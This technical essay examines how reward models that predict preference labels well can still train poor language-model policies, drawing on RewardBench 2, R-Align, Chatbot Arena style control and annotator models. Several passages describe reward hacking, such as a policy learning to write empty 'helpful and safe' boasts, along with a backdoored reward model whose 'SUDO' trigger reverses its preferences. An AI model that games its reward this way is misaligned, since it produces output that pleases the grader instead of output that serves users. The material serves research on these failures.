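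One of their examples is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last possible day. A system that assumes she acts rationally apart from random noise becomes very confident after six days that she doesn't care about finishing. When she does the work, the system attributes her whole sequence of actions to noise and returns to roughly its original estimate. A system that allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

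The error in that example comes from a bad theory of behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans then describe a case where the theory with the right goal may predict less well. Someone does a boring task each day for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her actions correctly on 99 per cent of days. One that models her goal correctly could be right every day, but it has to work out how each day's task serves the goal, and if it makes two mistakes, it predicts less accurately than the first system.

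The log score penalises the second system less, but it can still rank the first system higher. Suppose the first system gives a 99 per cent chance to another boring day every time. Its total log score is 99 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01, or −5.6 nats, and most of that comes from the last day. If the second system gives what actually happens a probability of 95 per cent each day, it scores −5.1 and wins. At 94 per cent it scores −6.2 and loses, although only the second system correctly represents what she wants. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, an assistant that relied on the first system would leave her doing the boring task.

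Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a system with the right goal would also predict finer details, such as how the person goes about the task, and so would get the better log score. They call this reasonable but use the history of language modelling to argue that understanding the mechanism behind the data doesn't always improve likelihood. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated text as a simple sequence of words had predicted it better than models built on trees.

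They suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the person's goals, much as Fang and colleagues scored only the tokens that depended on distant text. This would help with the boring task, because what happens on day 100 reveals the goal, but it would not help in the quality-and-length example. The informative comparisons in that example are those where the better response is shorter, and annotators choose the longer response in 73 per cent of them. Giving these comparisons more weight would increase the length-only model's lead.

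Another of their examples with the same difficulty is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available. A system that concludes he values smoking will predict his behaviour accurately in a wide range of situations, including ones that never arise. But he may not value smoking, and Steinhardt and Evans think an AI assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. Even unlimited data on his choices would not show whether he values smoking, because the theory that he does and the theory that he doesn't both predict that he smokes.

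One possible way forward they mention is to learn from choices that people make after careful thought, for example after consulting experts or trying out the options. For preference labels, this might mean asking annotators to check a response's claims before choosing. In the quality-and-length example, if checking reduced the influence of length below that of quality, the correct model of the labels would pick the better response every time.

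## What happens when policies are trained on reward models that predict labels well

A developer can test whether a reward model is useful by training a policy on its rewards and checking whether the policy improves. In each round, the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training method makes high-scoring responses more probable. One standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy in small steps, and developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting policy.

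Researchers who compare reward models by training policies on them mostly report the models' accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. Accuracy depends only on which reward is higher, while likelihood also depends on the size of the gap, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about likelihood.

### Seventeen reward models and one policy

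*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must give one good response a higher reward than three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. Malik and colleagues mostly decided which response was good by checking it rather than by asking people which they liked, so the test should be closer to the target than ordinary preference labels.

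They then used PPO to train the same policy, an open language model called Tulu 3 8B SFT, separately with each of 17 reward models. They measured each trained policy by its average score on nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | Score on RewardBench 2 | Score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Matched, but very inaccurate | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
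| Built on a different language model | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

Among the nine matched reward models, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark had no visible effect on the policies. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5.

The reward models with the highest scores produced some of the weakest policies. Three of them were based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is related to the Tulu model but had different later training. Two others were trained only on Skywork, a collection of labels whose prompts differed from those used to train the policy. A developer who picked the reward model with the highest score would have ended up with a policy at 54.5, barely better than the starting policy and 6.2 points below the best. Policies trained with the mismatched reward models were no worse than the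 starting policy, but they missed most of the possible improvement. Malik and colleagues repeated the policy training for the Llama-based reward models with a smaller penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the gap remained.

Accuracy on real preference labels was no better a guide to how well the policies performed. Malik and colleagues also tested the reward models on PPE, a benchmark that includes people's choices between chatbot responses. Two of the 17 reward models tied at 63.5 per cent, but the policy trained on the one matched to it scored 59.5, while the policy trained on the unmatched one scored 56.4.

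The experiment used only one starting policy. Malik and colleagues also reported results for the best copy of each policy saved during training, which would hide any deterioration later in the run.

### How a rare error becomes a common one

An error that hardly affects label prediction can ruin a policy, because training changes which responses the reward model has to score. Suppose half of a policy's responses are good, one in 10,000 is an empty boast that says only that it is helpful and safe, and the rest are weak. Annotators compare a good response with a weak one in 4,999 of every 5,000 comparisons, and with a boast in the remaining one. The table shows the rewards that match the annotators' choices exactly and the rewards assigned by two reward models, G and H.

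| | Good | Weak | Boast | KL divergence per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rewards | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Model G | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.0004 |
| Model H | 0.8 | 0 | −1.6 | 0.0041 |

Model G scores every response correctly except boasts, which it scores far too high. Model H ranks all the responses correctly but understates every gap between them by a fifth. After 10,000 held-out labels, G's expected lead over H in log likelihood is about 37 nats, a Bayes factor of roughly 10^16. The two models' accuracies differ by less than 0.02 percentage points.

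If the developer uses G to select the best of 16 responses, the error does little harm. A boast turns up among the 16 for only about one prompt in 600. But if the developer trains the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy),

where β sets the size of the penalty, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward/β).

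Malik and colleagues used a β of 0.05, at which the extra 2 points G gives a boast would multiply the odds of a boast over a good response by e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. A policy fully trained on G would therefore boast in response to almost every prompt, while one trained on H would almost always write a good response. Even with a β of 0.2, about four-fifths of the responses under G would be boasts.

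Real training usually stops well short of this limit, and the policy has to write a boast at least once before training can reinforce it. But the policy would write about ten boasts in its first 100,000 responses.

The limit on regret from an earlier section doesn't prevent this, because it covers only decisions about the cases over which we averaged the KL divergence, and those cases came from the starting policy. More labels on that policy's responses would only increase G's lead. To discover the error, the developer would need to label responses from the partly trained policy, and boasts would be common by then.

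### Two judges with nearly the same accuracy

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a collapse of this kind. It studies AI judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Two of these judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, which contains human preference labels, they scored 74.1 and 74.7 per cent.

Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's response with one that another model had written in advance, and the policy received +1 if the judge preferred its response and −1 otherwise. The average reward rose steadily under both judges. On separate tests of general ability, science and mathematics, coding, and instruction following, the policy kept improving when Qwen3-14B was the judge, but its average score collapsed when RRM-32B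 was the judge.

To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues looked at the judges' written reasons. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers a sympathetic response to a clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic response uses a bulleted list. The verdict is scored as correct, but a policy trained on such verdicts might learn to write lists instead of becoming more sympathetic.

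They call this spurious correctness, and measure it as

correct verdicts with unsound reasons / all correct verdicts.

On HelpSteer3, the figure was 40.0 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 59.0 per cent for RRM-32B. The gap was similar on the other two benchmarks.

Lai and colleagues then tuned judges of two sizes in two ways. One method rewarded the judge for every correct verdict. The other, which they call R-Align, rewarded it only if the verdict was correct and the reasons matched a reference explanation. They used each judge to train the Qwen3-8B policy, which averaged 53.9 on eight tests before this training.

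| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | Score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untuned | 72.9 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| 8B, tuned on labels | 72.9 | 44.6 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 59.7 |
| 14B, untuned | 74.1 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| 14B, tuned on labels | 75.5 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 61.7 |

Tuning the 14B judge on labels alone made it more accurate but made its reasons worse on all three benchmarks. For the 8B judge, label tuning raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7 to 89.2 per cent, while spurious correctness rose slightly on two benchmarks and fell slightly on the third. The policy trained with the tuned judge was half a point worse than the one trained with the untuned judge.

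R-Align produced the best policy at both sizes, although not on every test. Training with the 8B R-Align judge lowered the policy's score on a test of following precise instructions from 32.0 to 26.9.

These results are good evidence that two judges with equal accuracy can lead to very different policies, but weaker evidence that unsound reasons are the cause. When label tuning made the 14B judge's reasons worse, the policy improved by 0.3 points. The 8B judge's reasons improved slightly on HelpSteer3, but the policy got worse. Differences this small may be noise, but they don't support the idea that unsound reasons caused the gap.

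Lai and colleagues also report that accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the policies' scores, while the share of verdicts that were both correct and well reasoned had a correlation of 0.95. But for the six judges in the table, the correlation between accuracy and policy score is 0.81. The low overall figure therefore seems to come mostly from RRM-32B, and without it accuracy would have predicted the policies' scores fairly well.

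The measure depends heavily on another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and then assessed whether each judge's reasons matched them. It used human comments to write the explanations for HelpSteer3, but only the labels for the other benchmarks. Lai and colleagues compared its assessments with people's in 53 cases and found close agreement. They acknowledge that a verdict can have several valid reasons, so a judge might score lower for giving a good reason that the reference left out. A judge's written reasons may also not be what determined its verdict.

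### Rewards that change when the meaning doesn't

Some reward models return only a number, without reasons to check, but researchers can test them by changing a response's wording and seeing whether the ranking changes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports such tests on four reward models. In one test, a program finds the words that most affect each reward, and the language model GPT-4o rewrites them without changing the meaning. The program repeats this until the worse response gets the higher reward, up to a limit of 15 times. In another test, the researchers add a sentence to each response, for example warning that the better one may be harmful and saying that the worse one is helpful and safe.

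The table shows the results on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. The last two columns count only the comparisons that the model had ranked correctly before the change.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Reversed by rewording | Reversed by added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
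| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

The Llama-based Skywork model scored highest among the leading models Malik and colleagues list, but the researchers could reverse about two-fifths of its correct choices by rewording the responses.

Other researchers had sabotaged the most accurate of the four reward models by tampering with a tenth of its training examples so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its preferences. Adding that word reversed 92.5 per cent of its correct choices, but its accuracy on ordinary labels did not reveal the flaw. A policy couldn't exploit this particular flaw by itself, because it writes responses and not prompts.

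The figures come from a deliberate search for wording that causes a reversal, so they don't show how often ordinary rewording would cause one. Policy training also searches for responses with high rewards, but less directly, and the researchers did not train any policies. The added sentences might also change people's preferences, since someone could reasonably mark down a response that comes with a warning that it is dangerous.

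The attempted repairs give further evidence that accuracy tests can miss these errors. In one method, the researchers split the reward model's internal activity into thousands of features and used them to learn a correction to the reward. For the Llama-based Skywork model, this restored the right choice in 81.3 per cent of the comparisons with added sentences, but in only 20.5 per cent of the reworded ones. The correction for added sentences slightly lowered the model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, from 87.0 to 86.4 per cent, so a developer who chose by that benchmark would have kept the uncorrected model.

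### Rewards that are too close together

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still be a poor basis for training. Suppose a policy writes one of two responses to a prompt, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and their rewards are r₁ and r₂. If training slightly raises the log-odds of the first response, the average reward changes at the rate

p × (1 − p) × (r₁ − r₂).

When p is 0.5, a reward gap of 1 gives a rate of 0.25, and a gap of 0.01 gives 0.0025. The responses are in the same order either way, so accuracy is the same, but the training signal is a hundred times weaker with the smaller gap.

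*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) develops this point in terms of reward variance, which is how much rewards differ among a policy's responses to the same prompt. It proves that low variance makes improvement slow, however accurate the reward model is, so a less accurate reward model can improve a policy faster than a more accurate one. The variance also depends on which responses the policy tends to write, so a reward model may work well for one policy and badly for another. This might explain part of the harm from the mismatched reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment.

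A reward model can predict the labels as well as possible and still give the policy very little to learn from, because maximising likelihood matches the gap between two responses' rewards to how consistently annotators choose between them. If annotators prefer the better of two typical responses only 51 per cent of the time, the reward gap with the highest expected likelihood is 0.04.

### Where better label prediction helps

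Low accuracy is still a warning sign. The three least accurate reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment, some of which were trained on deliberately reversed labels, scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2. The policies trained on them scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The best of these policies scored about three points below the worst policy trained on the nine better matched models.

Accuracy is a much better guide when the developer uses the reward model only to select responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven sets of tasks. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had produced weak policies in the PPO experiment, but they selected better responses than any of the other 14 reward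 models in that experiment.

The example of the boasts suggests why selection is safer than training a policy, which has no fixed limit on how much more probable it can make a response. Choosing the best of 16 can make any response at most 16 times as probable as before, so responses that were very rare in the reward model's tests stay rare.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, provide more evidence that accurate reward models select good answers. They trained a series of reward models by maximum likelihood, mostly on 26 million comparisons that they had filtered and relabelled. On five sets of difficult questions, their two most accurate models selected better answers than any other model they tested. With nearly all of their models, the selected answers kept improving as there were more answers to choose from.

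Liu and colleagues nonetheless warn against relying on one benchmark. They cite earlier studies in which scores on the original RewardBench correlated weakly or even negatively with later performance. Among the 31 open reward models they compared, those scoring over 90 on RewardBench did not consistently do better on newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80.

They also tested whether more careful labelling helps, starting from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. Training on labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score to 71.4. When annotators also had guidance for each comparison and could check the responses with search engines and other AI models, the score rose to 74.2. These scores measure the reward model's accuracy, not the performance of policies, but the larger gain came from improving the labels while keeping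 the rest of the training procedure the same.

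## Modelling annotator quirks and style in order to set them aside

Careful labelling is expensive, so developers also try to correct for annotators' habits in the labels they already have. In the quality-and-length example, the reward model that learned the annotators' log-odds, q + 2l, where q is quality and l is length, predicted the labels best but picked the better response only half the time. If the developer fits both terms but ranks responses by the quality term alone, the fitted model still has the lowest possible loss on the labels, 0.387, and the ranking always picks the better response.

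A detail can be worth modelling even if no decision depends on it. The length term should not affect the ranking, but leaving it out of the model may distort the developer's estimate of quality.

### Leaving length out

Suppose that chatbot X always gives better answers than chatbot Y, but X's answer is shorter 80 per cent of the time. Annotators weigh quality and length as before. They choose X 95 per cent of the time when its answer is longer and 27 per cent when it is shorter, so X wins 41 per cent of all comparisons. A developer who estimates only one strength for each chatbot would put X 0.38 below Y on the log-odds scale and rank the worse chatbot first.

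Adding a length term corrects this. The log-odds that X wins are 3 when its answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter, so

strength + length = 3

strength − length = −1.

The solution is a strength of 1 for X relative to Y and a length effect of 2, which are the true values. The developer needs both kinds of comparison to solve for them. If X's answers were always shorter, a strength of 1 with a length effect of 2 would fit the labels exactly as well as a strength of −1 with no length effect.

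Leaving length out of the model can also inflate a chatbot's estimated strength. If X's answers were longer 80 per cent of the time, X would win 82 per cent of comparisons and its estimated strength would be 1.49 instead of 1. That could rank it above a third chatbot with better but shorter answers.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people choose between answers from two chatbots, and the votes determine a public ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group behind the site added style to the Bradley–Terry model:

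log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + Σ γ × z.

Each z measures a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the weight that voters give it. The style features were length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, z is a normalised version of

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

This is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The ranking uses only the strengths.

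LMSYS fitted the model with different sets of style terms and got these weights:

| Style terms included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

The weight on lists is more than three times as large when the model doesn't include length. Longer answers presumably contain more lists, so the weight on lists then includes part of the effect of length. A developer who looked only at formatting would have greatly overestimated how much voters like lists.

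With all four terms included, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th overall, and from 14th to 7th on hard prompts.

Those chatbots are now old, but the method is still in use. *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code that LMArena has used for its rankings, includes terms for style. In 2025 the company, now called Arena, tested terms for emoji and for tone, which another AI model had sorted into five categories from very negative to very positive. In that test, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

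According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes in May 2026 from conversations that had started with a single chatbot and then turned into a comparison. These votes favoured the answer on the left and chatbots from the same organisation as the one that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each bias. The position term is easy to justify because an answer's place on the screen has nothing to do with its quality.

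AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers, has a length-controlled version that works in a similar way. It predicts how often a chatbot would win if its answers were the same length as its rival's. Its length term is

tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences),

which is 0.76 for a difference of one standard deviation and can never exceed 1, so an extremely long answer counts for little more than a long one.

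### A separate output for length

Developers can build the same idea into a reward model by giving it two outputs, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of the two predicts the preference label. Afterwards, they discard the length output and train the policy on the quality output.

This is harder than correcting a ranking of chatbots. In the Arena model, each chatbot has a single strength, which can't change with the length of a particular answer. A reward model computes its quality output from the whole response, so that output can depend on length. The quality output could therefore learn q + 2l by itself, and the model would predict the labels equally well with the length output contributing nothing.

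One remedy is to penalise correlation between the quality output and length during training. But if better responses do tend to be longer, the penalty also removes some of the quality signal. Suppose the longer response is better 80 per cent of the time. If q (which response is better) and l (which is longer) are each coded as +1 or −1, their correlation is 0.6, and the closest output to q that is uncorrelated with l is q − 0.6l. This gives the better response a lead of 1.6 when it is shorter but only 0.4 when it is longer, so a policy trained on it would get extra reward for brevity.

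### Modelling each annotator

Annotators also differ from each other. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a model for cases where several people judge the same items and nobody knows the right answers. It gives each person their own error rates and estimates these together with the answers.

Suppose one annotator picks the better response 90 per cent of the time and two others do so 60 per cent of the time. The first prefers response 1 and the other two prefer response 2. A majority vote would favour response 2. If both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of response 1 are

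(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 4,

so there is an 80 per cent chance that response 1 is better.

The model can estimate the error rates from how often people agree. Here the first annotator agrees with each of the others 58 per cent of the time, while the other two agree with each other 52 per cent of the time. For each annotator, let e be twice the accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives zero. If errors are independent and equally common for both answers, then for any pair of annotators

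2 × agreement − 1 = e₁ × e₂.

The three products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The first annotator's e is therefore √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04), or 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90 per cent if we assume she does better than chance. With more annotators and more possible answers, a computer alternates between estimating the answers from the error rates and the error rates from the answers.

This calculation assumes that annotators make errors independently, which isn't true if they share a taste for length. In the quality-and-length example, with many annotators per comparison, the model would infer that the longer response is always correct and that annotators are 84 per cent accurate, when they actually pick the better response 61 per cent of the time. The method can remove habits that differ between annotators, but it treats a habit they all share as part of the correct answer.

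Later researchers trained neural networks to model individual annotators. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) predicted the labels that particular people would give in eight data sets, including ones on hate speech and humour. Their network used a learned set of numbers for each annotator and another that summarised the annotator's other labels. Accuracy rose by 4 to 17 per cent on four data sets with more than 50 annotators. Adding only a code identifying the annotator to the text made predictions worse. On one data set about emotions, the code lowered a model's accuracy from 63.0 to 60.9 per cent, while the learned numbers raised it to as much as 70.0 per cent.

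These gains are in predicting how each annotator will label an item. To set a quirk aside, a developer must also know which differences between annotators are errors, and Deng and colleagues say there is no easy way to tell a mistaken label from a subjective one.

A person's habits are also hard to detect from a few labels. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who had each labelled the same pairs of sentences and explained their answers. A classifier given one answer and its explanation identified the writer 57.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Given the average of 50 answers and explanations from the same person, it was right 96.4 per cent of the time.

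The same study trained language models to imitate one annotator by contrasting that person's answers with other annotators' answers to the same question. It treated those other answers as valid but less typical of that annotator. This is reasonable for imitation, but a developer who wants to know which response is better can't treat every answer as valid.

### How strong a preference is

Preference labels don't record how strongly someone preferred the chosen response. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in other records of the annotation process, such as how long each decision took. People often decide faster when their preference is strong, but some people decide slowly even then.

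ResponseRank deals with this without modelling anyone's speed. It sorts comparisons into groups, such as all those by one annotator, and uses only the order of response times within each group. Training then favours a larger reward gap for comparisons that the annotator made faster. For a group of two, where s₁ is the reward gap for the stronger preference and s₂ the gap for the weaker one, it maximises

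e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1).

Gaps of 2 and 1 give a likelihood of 0.49 if the larger gap belongs to the stronger preference, and 0.22 if it belongs to the weaker one. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would give the same likelihood in both cases. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals of strength on MultiPref, a data set with 227 annotators and four labels for each comparison. They averaged the results over 30 training runs.

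| Signal of strength | Result on RewardBench 2 compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points better |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 0.6 points better, possibly by chance |
| Response time | Poor |

The method matched ordinary training with about 30 per cent fewer comparisons when it used agreement. Response times may have failed because the annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference and explain their choice, which added time. Simpler labelling tasks might give more useful response times.

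Agreement between annotators can reflect a shared quirk as easily as quality. In the quality-and-length example, annotators agree most when the better response is also the longer one. But RewardBench 2 mostly tests reward models on responses that someone has checked, so the 3-point gain suggests that agreement in MultiPref reflected more than shared tastes. Kaufmann and colleagues did not use these reward models to train a language model policy, so it is unknown whether the gain would carry over to one.

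### Stopping bad data from changing a good estimate

Adding terms for quirks can do harm if those terms are wrong, because when an analyst fits all the parts of a model together, a mistake in one part can distort the estimates in another. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, study a remedy called cutting feedback, in which the analyst estimates one part of the model from data she trusts, then uses that estimate in the doubtful part without letting the doubtful data change it.

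In their simplest example, the analyst estimates a quantity whose true value is 0. She has 100 unbiased observations of it and 1,000 biased ones, which are too high by 1 on average. She includes a term for the bias in her model but wrongly assumes the bias is small, giving it a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimates below are calculated from the averages in their simulated data, and the log scores are theirs.

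| | True value | Everything fitted together | Feedback cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | 0 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Bias | 1 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Log score on sound data | | −165.0 | −144.5 |
| Log score on biased data | | −1,423.2 | −1,443.4 |

The full model assumes the bias is small, so it fits the high values partly by raising its estimate of the quantity itself. Cutting feedback estimates both the quantity and the bias almost correctly, but it predicts the biased data worse by 20 nats. An analyst who chose by likelihood on the larger, biased data set would pick the full model, even though its estimates are worse.

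The same thing happened in a simulated medical study where the treatment had no effect. One part of the model predicted who received treatment, and the other used those predictions to adjust for differences between patients when estimating the effect. Only the first part was correct. When the second part was prevented from influencing the first, the estimated effect was close to zero. Fitting both parts together predicted patients' outcomes better by 2.5 nats but gave a misleading negative effect.

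A developer could apply this to a reward model if she had a few hundred expert-checked responses and a million ordinary preference labels. She would estimate quality from the checked responses alone, hold that estimate fixed, and use the ordinary labels only to learn how annotators depart from it. The ordinary labels could then no longer bias the quality estimate towards longer responses. With so few checked responses the estimate would be noisy, so cutting feedback makes sense only if the bias in the labels is worse than the noise.

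Jacob and colleagues propose choosing between the methods by how well they predict the trusted data. This works only after someone has decided which data to trust and what the quantity of interest means.

### Deciding what counts as quality

All these corrections depend on someone being able to say which part of a preference is quality and which is quirk. The likelihood can't settle this. In the quality-and-length example, we can write the log-odds as

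q + 2l = (q + k × l) + (2 − k) × l,

where the bracket is the part that the developer keeps for ranking and the rest is what she discards. Every value of k gives the same prediction for every label, so the loss is 0.387 whichever she chooses.

Longer answers are often better in some ways. When people ask how to take a medicine safely, for example, longer answers tend to mention more of the drugs that interact with it, which readers need to know. But they also contain more padding, which annotators mistake for thoroughness. Let q now stand for everything about an answer's quality except the extra information about interactions, and k for the value of that information.

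| What the extra information is worth | Right choices when ranking by q alone | Right choices when ranking by q + 2l |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| k = 1.5 | 50% | 100% |

If k is 0.5, an answer that is better in other ways is still the right choice when it is shorter, so discarding the whole length term works. If k is 1.5, the longer answer is always the right choice, and the uncorrected reward model gets every choice right. Discarding the length term then makes the model choose wrongly whenever the shorter answer is better in other ways.

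LMSYS acknowledge that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation, and note that working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better. Tone raises the same problem. In Arena's data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, which Arena attributes to users who asked the chatbot to insult them. The harsh tone was part of a good answer for those users, so a single tone term for all prompts would wrongly discount it.

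Experiments can measure some of what the labels alone don't show. LMSYS planned randomised trials that vary length and formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues did something similar by rewriting responses, in some cases to make them longer. Such tests show how much annotators like padding for its own sake, but not what the extra information in a naturally longer answer is worth.

To set aside annotators' quirks and style, a developer needs evidence of quality that doesn't come from the same annotators. One option is to plant mistakes in the answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws, so the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer before anyone judged it. Another option is to compare preferences with more concrete measures of performance. *Style Outweighs Substance* did this for AI judges and found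 that their preferences did not correlate with those measures.

In the medicine example, a small number of careful reviews would be enough. Suppose pharmacists compare pairs in which the shorter answer is better in other ways. They check every claim and aren't swayed by padding, so the log-odds that they choose the shorter answer are 1 − k. They would choose it 62 per cent of the time if k is 0.5 and 38 per cent if k is 1.5. With 100 such pairs, the majority choice would indicate the wrong value only about 1 per cent of the time, whereas a million ordinary labels would not help. But if the pharmacists also liked padding, estimates of k based on their choices would be too high.

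Users' later actions are another source of evidence. In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of AI agents that uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent produces or ask it to try again. People can download a file because it looks impressive, so these signals need checking too.

The answer may also differ between uses. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes differently when chatbots searched the web than in ordinary conversation. It returned to the plain Bradley–Terry model as the default for its search ranking while it studied the difference.
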